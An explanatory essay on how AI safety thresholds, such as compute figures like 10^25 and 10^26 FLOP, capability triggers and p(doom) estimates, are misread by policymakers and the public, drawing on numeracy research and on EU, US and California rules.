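# Communicating quantitative AI safety thresholds to policymakers and the public

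## Three kinds of AI safety number and the people who must read them

AI safety thresholds are points, set in advance, at which a developer or a government has to report an AI model, test it further, guard it more closely or hold it back. Specialists set the thresholds, and legislators, officials, journalists and voters then have to work out what they mean and whether to support the rules based on them. Most experiments on how people read risk figures come from medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis, so anyone writing about AI thresholds has to borrow from those fields and remember which findings nobody has yet tested on AI.

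The debate about AI safety mostly uses three kinds of number: amounts of computing, levels of ability or harm, and probabilities of catastrophe. These measure different things, although a news story can put all three in one paragraph.

### Compute: what goes into a model

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under certain duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that, under the Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times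 higher, at 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records that President Trump revoked the order upon entering office.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps that computers perform to train a model. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed, so the two measures are easy to confuse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's rating to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

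Even with a plain count such as training compute, two careful people could report different totals for the same model, depending on which stages they include. Developers first train a model in one very large run (pre-training), then refine it with further, smaller rounds (fine-tuning). Heim and Koessler would count only the large run, whereas a recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, the gap was small because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

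A provider whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may keep training the model and may sell it, provided it meets the duties that apply above it. Under a compute cap, the provider would have to stop. The word "limit" can mean either a threshold or a cap. Heim and Koessler introduce compute thresholds as "limits", and a reader who hears that Europe has set a limit of 10^25 FLOP could reasonably conclude that models trained with more compute are illegal there.

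A compute figure measures an input to training. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a model's average prediction error falls quite smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities improve less predictably. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the compute figure alone. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, want regulators to use them only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

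### Capability: what a model can do

A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers safeguards once a model has it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models, uses the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Executive Order 14110 had similar wording alongside its compute figure. The models of concern it described included those "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That phrase contains no number, but it works as a quantity because "substantially" marks a level, and somebody has to decide when a model has reached it.

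Capability thresholds are the commonest type in companies' own safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because they sit closer to the danger than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. They leave out whatever happens after release: who uses the model, for what, and against which defences. (A harm threshold fixes on the far end of that chain, an amount of damage such as a number of deaths or dollars.)

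People have previously confused whether something can cause harm with how much harm it causes and how often. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer put in its top group of carcinogens in 2015. The classification meant that processed meat can cause cancer, but it did not indicate how much the risk increases. Widespread alarm followed, largely because nobody had made that difference clear. An announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold invites the same misreading, though the research described here includes no experiment on such announcements.

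### Probability: what someone believes

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right. A Substack note (Ali, 2026) gave Hubinger's personal estimate as a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Later the same day, the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) gave the figure as 10%, a point estimate instead of a lower bound. Maxwell's summary also included a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is missing from Ali's.

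A figure like this, informally called a p(doom), measures one person's degree of belief. The Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can base on records of many flights and on failures that engineers understand. No such record exists for human extinction, so two well-informed researchers can give very different estimates without either making an arithmetic mistake.

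Hubinger's 10% is also not a threshold, because no duty begins when his estimate passes some value. The estimate would be relevant to a threshold only if a government or company adopted a risk threshold, which is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period above which it considers the risk unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct link between a rule and its effect on society, but also the hardest to put into practice because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

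### How well adults handle numbers

How much of this readers can follow depends partly on their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. The largest body of evidence comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which tests adults aged 16 to 65. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines numeracy more broadly than arithmetic, to include "reasoning critically with mathematical content" in adult life.

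According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), the test draws on a pool of 80 tasks, 28 of which concern data and chance. One sample task involves a threshold. A cold store must stay between −20°C and −15°C, and the respondent marks which temperatures in a table fall inside that range. In another, the respondent has to find and correct wrong values typed into a wallpaper calculator. The latest round added very simple exercises for the weakest performers, such as estimating quantities from photographs.

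The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* sorts the results into six levels, with these average shares across the participating member countries:

| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers, given pictures or a simple layout |
| 1 | 16.3% | Use decimals, common fractions and percentages when the mathematics is explicit |
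| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Combine several conditions or data sources, with more formal notation |
| 4 | 12.2% | Solve multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings, with some information left implicit |
| 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim |

More than half of adults are at Level 2 or lower. People at Level 1 should be able to understand a bare "10%". Deciding whether a table of test scores supports a company's claim that its model is below a capability threshold looks much more like a Level 5 task, and fewer than one adult in fifty reaches that level.

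Scores vary widely between and within countries. The share of adults at Level 1 or below is 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile. American adults score 249 points on average, compared with 263 across the OECD, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths of the population is unusually wide in the United States, at more than 160 points compared with an average of 144. A later OECD count, which includes everyone at Level 1 or below in either numeracy or literacy, puts the share at 31% of adults on average and 37% in the United States, where it has grown over the past decade. (About 1.6 percentage points of the 31% are people who couldn't take the test because of a language barrier, and whose scores the OECD estimated from their background.) These figures are for whole populations, and legislators may differ from them.

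Psychologists who study risk communication use much shorter tests. IHA's *Why Are You Giving Me This Number?*, an account of a talk by the health-communication researcher Brian Zikmund-Fisher, gives examples of the two main types of item. For an objective item, people pick the highest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while for a subjective item they rate how good they are at working with fractions. Zikmund-Fisher warned against treating education as a stand-in for either. Both types are useful because skill and confidence with numbers each help predict how well people make medical and financial decisions, according to research cited in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*.

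High numeracy doesn't guarantee a neutral reading, though. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports an experiment with two data problems, one about a rash and one about crime. In both, numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with what they already thought. Psychologists call this motivated numeracy. If it carries over to AI, a compute or risk figure could further divide numerate readers who already disagree about AI.

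### Format and frame

A writer can't change the reader's numeracy but can choose how to write the number. Format is the way one and the same quantity appears, for example 40% or four in ten. In principle the choice should make no difference to anyone's decision, as *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* points out, but people do understand some formats better than others. Nor is this only a matter of helping weak readers: the National Academy of Medicine's *Strategies to Enhance Numeracy Skills* notes that clear presentation helps highly numerate people too. A frame is something else, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Here is Hubinger's estimate written four ways:

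- One AI safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.
- One AI safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 1 in 10.
- One AI safety researcher thinks it unlikely, but quite possible, that AI kills all humans within ten years.
- Think of a girl who is eight today. One AI safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills her, and everyone else, before she turns eighteen at more than 10%.

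The percentage, the "1 in 10" and the verbal version differ only in format, though the verbal version also loses information, since "unlikely" could mean 10% or 30%. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, digits are precise but people with low numeracy often misread them, while words are easier to understand but mean different things to different people. The sentence about the girl keeps the digits but changes the frame from humanity to a child. Medical researchers often use "framing" more narrowly, for the choice between presenting a gain and presenting a loss, such as the chance of surviving an operation or the chance of dying in it.

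All four sentences name the harm, the period and the fact that this is one person's estimate. "The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%" would leave all of that out. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, objects to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" on similar grounds, and prefers saying that every year 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. That version gives a group of people to count, but no such group exists for human extinction, so the best a writer can do is say whose belief the number is and exactly what it covers.

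### What it means for a format to work

The fullest evidence on which format is best comes from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review of 316 articles, published up to 2020, on communicating health probabilities. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), which introduces the results, concludes that no format does best on every outcome.

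The table lists the six outcomes that matter for AI thresholds. For each one, it gives the number of findings on single probabilities that the project's reviewers collected in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* and *Part 2* (both Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Question about the reader | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Can they state the figure with the text in front of them? | 91, including recall |
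| Recall | Can they state it once the text is gone? | Included above |
| Correct ranking | Can they pick the larger of two quantities? | 59 |
| Sound decisions | Do they act in a way that fits the figure and their own aims? | 67, on intentions and behaviour, whether sound or not |
| Trust | Do they find the information credible? | 16 |
| Support for a policy | Do they back the rule? | None: not an outcome in the review |

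Researchers have focused far more on how large or worrying a probability seems to people, with 282 findings. This limits how useful the research is for AI policy, where trust and support are often the main goal. Ancker and colleagues also rated most of the evidence on reading, recall and ranking as weak or insufficient, mainly because the studies differed too much to compare.

Where the evidence is good, a format's effects do differ by outcome, as with "1 in X". Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker report that people judge a chance of 1 in 100 to be larger than a chance of 1%, and that the "1 in X" format makes it harder to tell which of two probabilities is greater. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence that the format makes chances seem larger as strong, though six of the findings they weighed showed no such effect. They also found moderate to strong evidence that the format affects what people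 do or intend to do, which they found for only two other devices, anecdotes and gain-loss framing.

Relative comparisons have a similar effect. Telling people how many times larger a risk becomes affects their intentions more than giving them the probabilities before and after, but people calculate more accurately from the probabilities, according to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker. If a developer finds that a new model triples the chance of some kind of attack, saying that the attack is "three times as likely" will probably win more support for safeguards, but saying that its probability is "up from 1% to 3%" helps a legislator weigh the size of the risk against the cost of the safeguards.

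## How readers understand a compute figure such as 10^26

The exponent in 10^26, the raised 26, is the number of zeros after the 1. Written out, the figure is 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has one zero fewer, so it is a tenth as large, but readers who compare only the exponents may think the two thresholds are close, because 25 and 26 differ by only 4%.

Specialists can slip into reading exponents this way too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the cap as "a little lower" than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download. MIRI estimates that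 these models used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or four and five times the cap. That gap looks small on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but it means a company could not legally train such a model under the agreement.

### Lost superscripts and mistaken speeds

When someone pastes text from a web page into an email or a plain-text file, the raised exponent often drops down to the line, and 10^26 becomes 1026. In a text-only copy of MIRI's article, the agreement prohibits training runs "above 1024 FLOP", a number of operations that a phone performs in less than a millionth of a second. A text-only copy of an article about large numbers in the science magazine Nautilus likewise gives a million as "106" and the mass of the sun as "1033 grams". MIRI also writes its cap as 1e24, a computing notation that stays intact when copied but that many lay readers won't know. "10 to the 26th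 power" also stays intact, and understanding it requires only school mathematics.

Readers can't be relied on to catch such a slip. In an experiment with 300 people, Appelman found that several struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and mathematical errors in news stories they had just read (*Numbers in News Articles*). Those who believed they had seen an error rated the story and its source lower, whether or not there was one.

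Speakers also get the number of zeros wrong. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022), a study of government spending, opens with the example of President Biden giving the cost of a Central American initiative as "almost $800 billion" when it was $750 million. He was off by a factor of about a thousand, which is like saying 10^26 instead of 10^23.

Readers can also mistake the total number of operations for a speed, because "FLOPs" can be the plural of FLOP or an abbreviation for FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP" for the total. They also point out that Executive Order 14110 had a second compute threshold, for clusters of computers, which it stated as a speed. A cluster at that threshold, 10^20 operations per second, would take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. A reader who took 10^26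 for a speed might well conclude that the rule would never apply to anyone, because reaching that speed would take a hundred billion chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second.

### Millions and billions on a line

Psychologists test people's sense of large numbers by asking them to mark where a number belongs on a blank line. Landy (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, tested American adults on numbers the size of public budgets. About half placed them roughly correctly. Nearly all the others put 1 million about halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, which is where 500 million belongs. A million is a thousandth of a billion, so its mark should almost touch the left-hand end. Later accounts give the share who make this error as 35% or 40%.

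According to Nautilus, these people did well within the millions, easily comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. They seemed to take "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as evenly spaced steps, like 1, 2, 3 and 4. Exponents look even more like a counting sequence, so readers will probably make the same error with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. The only direct evidence is thin. Nautilus reports unpublished work by Landy in which powers of ten confused people more than words did, while writing out all the zeros was no better than writing "million" or "billion".

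The difficulty may not extend to every large number. *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* found that people were as accurate with numbers up to 100 million as with small ones, perhaps because they mentally crossed out the zeros, or because the scale stopped short of a billion. Crossing out shared zeros is also a good way to read compute figures, since removing 25 zeros from both 10^25 and 10^26 leaves 1 and 10.

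Misplacing a million on a number line matters because it affects people's opinions about policy. Guay, Chandler and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise*, gave 52 American politics students two excerpts from news stories about budget cuts and asked how much impact each cut would have on the budget. Among students who made large errors on the number line, 30% called a cut of about 5% "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10% of the more accurate students.

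Half of the students then did a ten-minute exercise. Each held a five-foot string, along which a billion bacteria would fit side by side, and shaded the length that a million would take up. On average they shaded 9.74% of the string, nearly a hundred times the correct 0.1%. After the instructor showed them the right answer, they lowered their ratings of the budget cuts by three quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect that was still present eight weeks later. The other students got better at the number line just from practising it, but their opinions of the cuts did not change. So a person can learn to place a number correctly and still not apply that knowledge to a policy question. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 52 students, all from one course.

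People also often know the order of things without knowing how far apart they are. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, cite research in which most students could put the major events of the earth's history in order but had little idea how much time separated them. Their own experiment, with 80 students, compared two ways of teaching such scales. Some students solved puzzles in which they sorted events or distances into order. Others drew ten one-metre lines, the first representing their own lifetime and the last the age of the earth, and marked on each new line where all the previous ones would fit. Drawing the nested lines improved students' estimates, including for numbers they hadn't practised. A reader who knows only that 10^26 is higher than 10^25 is like the students who did the puzzles, who practised only putting things in order.

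### A smaller number in any unit

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tried a quicker remedy, restating a large total as an amount per person. In March 2020 they asked 392 Americans to rate, out of 100, how well a pandemic relief package would work. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, others about payments of either $1,200 or $24,000 per person. In both cases the larger amount was twenty times the smaller, but it raised ratings by about 36 points for individual payments and only about 10 for national totals. The researchers acknowledge that the two versions weren't quite equivalent, because a national package pays for much more than cheques to individuals.

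Their next experiments avoid that problem. About 400 people learned the costs of eight government programmes and then ranked them from memory, with a bonus for accuracy. People who saw the cost per head put 19.2 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, and people who saw national totals got 17.9, where guessing would give 14. The researchers then replaced cost per head with a unit that nobody uses, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, which is what the materials for the US Capitol's dome would cost. This helped about as much. People who saw costs in capitol domes got 19.9 pairs right, and people who saw totals got 18.3. In a last experiment, people chose the cheaper of two programmes 69% of the time when they saw costs per head and 63% when they saw totals.

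These gains are modest, but the result with the domes is encouraging for people who write about compute, because laypeople have no familiar unit for it. If small numbers help even in an unfamiliar unit, a writer could use 10^25 FLOP as the unit and say that Europe's threshold is 1 and the revoked American one was 10. None of the experiments described here tested this, though it would be easy to test.

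### Logarithmic charts and earthquakes

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the amount by ten. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, so on an ordinary axis all but the latest models would lie flat along the bottom. But a logarithmic axis also makes 10^25 and 10^26 look close together, although the second is ten times the first.

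The COVID-19 pandemic led to experiments on logarithmic axes, since newspapers were printing the same death counts on both linear and logarithmic charts. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the deaths so far on one of the two charts and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% of those with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences. The evidence on preferences conflicts, though. Sevi and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in Canada, reported in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, and found that the choice of scale did not affect support for confinement.

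A linear axis is safer for a chart that compares only two thresholds. If a bar ten centimetres long represents 10^26, the bar for 10^25 is one centimetre long and the bar for MIRI's cap of 10^24 is one millimetre long.

Earthquake magnitude is the logarithmic scale that the public knows best. Each whole step means ten times the ground motion on a seismograph and about 32 times the energy released. People aren't good at interpreting the scale, despite long exposure to it. *The Effects of Earthquake Measurement Concepts and Magnitude Anchoring on Individuals' Perceptions of Earthquake Risk* (Celsi, Wolfinbarger and Wald, 2005), a study of Californians, found that people associated the magnitude in the news with the shaking they had felt themselves, even though shaking weakens with distance. Someone who felt a magnitude 7 earthquake only faintly, from far away, may conclude that a 7 is bearable.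 News reports of earthquakes at least include where the damage was, whereas a figure of 10^26 on its own gives readers no comparable context.

### Adding a comparison

Another approach keeps the number and adds a sentence that restates it in more familiar terms. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) call these sentences "perspectives". They had members of the public write and rate perspectives for numbers from news articles, then tested the perspectives in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants. For "Americans own almost 300 million firearms", the top-rated perspective was that this is about one firearm for every person in the United States. People who read perspectives were better at recalling the numbers, estimating numbers they hadn't seen and noticing when a number had been altered. *To Put That in Perspective*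 (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) reports a later experiment that found benefits lasting up to six weeks.

An experiment by data journalists seems to contradict this. *Communicating large amounts* describes an online game in which players from 66 countries gave about 32,000 answers, each time trying to pick the right order of magnitude from three options. They did better when the options were in digits or words than when they were comparisons, such as the lifetime earnings of an average employee. Players who said they were journalists scored slightly below average. The players were self-selected, and they were guessing amounts rather than interpreting figures they had been given. The game also replaced the figure with a comparison, whereas Barrio and colleagues gave the comparison alongside the figure. This difference is a good reason to print both.

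Some comparisons in the game did work. Only four in ten players got the French government's budget right when the options were in euros, but four in five did when the right answer read "twice the budget of Spain". Most of them probably had no idea what Spain spends, but they knew that the two countries are roughly alike. When they compared the budget of the European institutions with Sweden's, they did slightly worse than chance. A comparison between an AI training run and another huge computation, such as a national weather forecast, would fail in the same way for readers who have no idea how much computing a forecast takes.

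The multiplier in a comparison also matters. Goldstein, writing about the 2018 experiments, notes that "roughly the population of California" works better than "roughly 10 times the population of Oklahoma", though both are about equally accurate. Rounding also helps. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Hofman and Goldstein report a randomised experiment in which people who read news stories with round numbers came closer to the exact values afterwards than people who had read the exact values.

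### 10^26 operations as time

Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that in a large training run, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to perform 10^26 operations. If 100,000 of these chips shared the work equally, they would need about 29 days.

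Both answers are correct, but they leave opposite impressions. "7,900 years" makes the threshold sound unreachable, while "29 days" makes it sound routine for a company with 100,000 chips. Keeping the time fixed and varying the number of chips is clearer, as in this table, which uses the same assumptions throughout. Like the nested timelines, the table starts from something small.

| Chips | Running time | Total operations | Rule at about this level |
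|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 4 × 10^14 | None |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.3 × 10^22 | MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring (10^22) |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10^24 | MIRI's proposed cap |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10^25 | EU AI Act |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |

The time depends heavily on the assumptions. At full speed, the single chip would need about 3,200 years instead of 7,900. Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast, would need about 25,000 years at 40% utilisation. That is an eightfold range for the same threshold, and each new generation of chips shortens the time further. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach its cap of 10^24. That implies just under 10^15 operations a second for each chip, roughly the H100's rated maximum. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years. A writer who gives a time should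 name the chip, the utilisation and the year.

### 10^26 operations as money

The same 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds equal about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars. Since cost rises in proportion to compute, a 10^26 run would cost roughly $100 million.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, paired a compute threshold with a dollar figure. It would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Legislators can grasp $100 million far more easily than 10^26, and can better judge from it whether the bill would affect a university laboratory or a small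 start-up. The figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, so it shouldn't be read as the whole cost of developing a model.

In SB 1047 the dollar figure was a legal test in its own right, and it would have diverged from the compute test as computing got cheaper. If the rental price of a chip fell from $2 to $1 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure each year with consumer prices, which would have widened the gap. Heim and Koessler warn that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and a dollar test excludes them, which is an argument for letting the two tests diverge. But anyone who explained the bill by saying that 10^26 operations "means" $100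 million would have been right only for a while.

A sum of money needs a comparison too. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti et al., 2023) uses the example of $100 million, which is about 30 cents for every person in the United States, the price of a high-end private jet, or 0.01% of the American military budget. When the study asked people to act as editors and choose among such sentences, the simple amount per person did about as well as comparisons fitted to the story, and no single method suited every reader and context. For SB 1047, 30 cents per person would be a poor choice because it suggests that the public pays for the computing, when the developer does. The jet comparison at least shows what kind of buyer could afford $100 million.

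### 10^26 operations as a ratio

By MIRI's estimates, 10^26 operations is about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and 20 times that used to train gpt-oss-120B. A ratio like this requires no assumptions about chips or rental prices, and it compares one AI model with another, as players of the online game compared France with Spain. But it depends on an estimate of the model's compute, and it helps only readers who have heard of the model. Large multipliers are also hard to use, so the comparison works better for the EU's 10^25 threshold, which is two to two and a half times the compute of either model, than for 10^26.

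A reader could also take "25 times DeepSeek-R1" to mean 25 times as capable, which doesn't follow. The comparison also becomes outdated quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow 25-fold in about two years and four months, so a threshold that sounds remote when a bill is drafted may be routine by the time it takes effect. As developers learn to use compute more efficiently, the amount needed for a given level of ability also falls, by about threefold each year according to an estimate MIRI cites. MIRI thinks the recent pace is much faster. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations two years from now would match one that takes 9 × 10^26 today.

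## What a compute threshold is taken to say about danger

Some people take a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models above a certain size for a closer look, because size is an easy way to find the models worth examining. Others take it to mean that models above that size are dangerous and smaller ones are safe. Legislators have mostly written compute thresholds as filters, but the second reading is common in public argument.

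Suppose that 40 models are above a compute threshold, and evaluators examine all 40 and find three that need stronger safeguards. The threshold was useful as a filter if it meant that evaluators did not have to examine hundreds of smaller models. But anyone who assumed that every model above the threshold needed stronger safeguards would have been wrong about 37 of the 40.

Whether the figure is read as a filter or a verdict also affects where it should be set. Examining a harmless model takes some time and money, but overlooking a dangerous one could do far more harm, so a regulator who wants a filter should set the figure fairly low and expect most of the models it catches to be harmless. Anyone who reads the same low figure as a verdict will think the regulator is alarmist and feel reassured about every model below the figure, even though the filter gives no information about those models.

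### Thresholds in force and proposed

The table lists the main compute figures in the American and European debate as of December 2026.

| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | Status | What follows above the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify, evaluate and report |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | The developer must publish safety information |
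| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Draft | The model would count as a frontier model |
| MIRI's draft international agreement | 10^24 | Proposal | Nobody may train the model |

Only MIRI's figure is a cap. A developer could lawfully pass any of the others.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest example of a filter. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the statute's definition of a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier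 developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains their safety standards and how they assess risk, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Neither duty depends on anyone finding that a model is dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. That aim only makes sense if legislators don't yet know which models are dangerous.

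New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international rules and finds that they converge on how to govern AI but differ on which models and companies to cover.

The EU's Act classifies models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which sounds like a conclusion somebody reached after examining the model. Legally it is a presumption, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. But a headline can easily omit "presumed", just as Maxwell's headline omitted the "more than" in Hubinger's estimate.

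### How a filter turns into a verdict

News coverage of the American bills suggests that journalists can change the meaning of a compute threshold with little rewording and without getting any fact wrong. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) calls the figure in Anthropic's proposal a "safety cutoff", which implies that models below it are safe and models above it are unsafe. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), models above 10^25 "get policed as frontier". These are two phrases from two minor outlets, and they don't show how many readers draw the wrong conclusion.

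Policy analysts also simplify the link between compute and danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an analysis of SB 53, writes that compute thresholds "attempt to capture the most risky models". It adds that models below the threshold may still pose risks, citing DeepSeek's latest models. SB 53 would not cover them, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

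The DeepSeek case suggests that lowering the threshold might not fix the problem. How easily an attacker can hijack a model depends largely on how its developer trained it to resist attacks, and models of the same size can differ greatly in this. A lower threshold might also have missed the DeepSeek models, since MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's training compute was well below even the EU's threshold.

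In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He was objecting that the threshold would miss those models, and predicting that people would read it as a verdict on danger and assume any model below it was safe. Clearer wording could correct that assumption, but covering the smaller models would require a different rule.

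Newsom's later decisions only partly fit the argument. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same compute figure as SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

### Two meanings of "the frontier"

In a dispute in late 2026, the two sides used the word "frontier" to mean different things. In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

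Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. This time Sacks said that 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. EconoTimes reported that he argued rules meant for the most advanced systems would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that rich companies could absorb more easily.

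Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

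Both men could be right, because Sacks was measuring the distance to the largest training runs and McCandlish was talking about the strongest abilities. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations outperformed all its rivals, it would be at the frontier by McCandlish's measure but only a twentieth of the way there by Sacks's. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover this model, but one of 10^26 would not.

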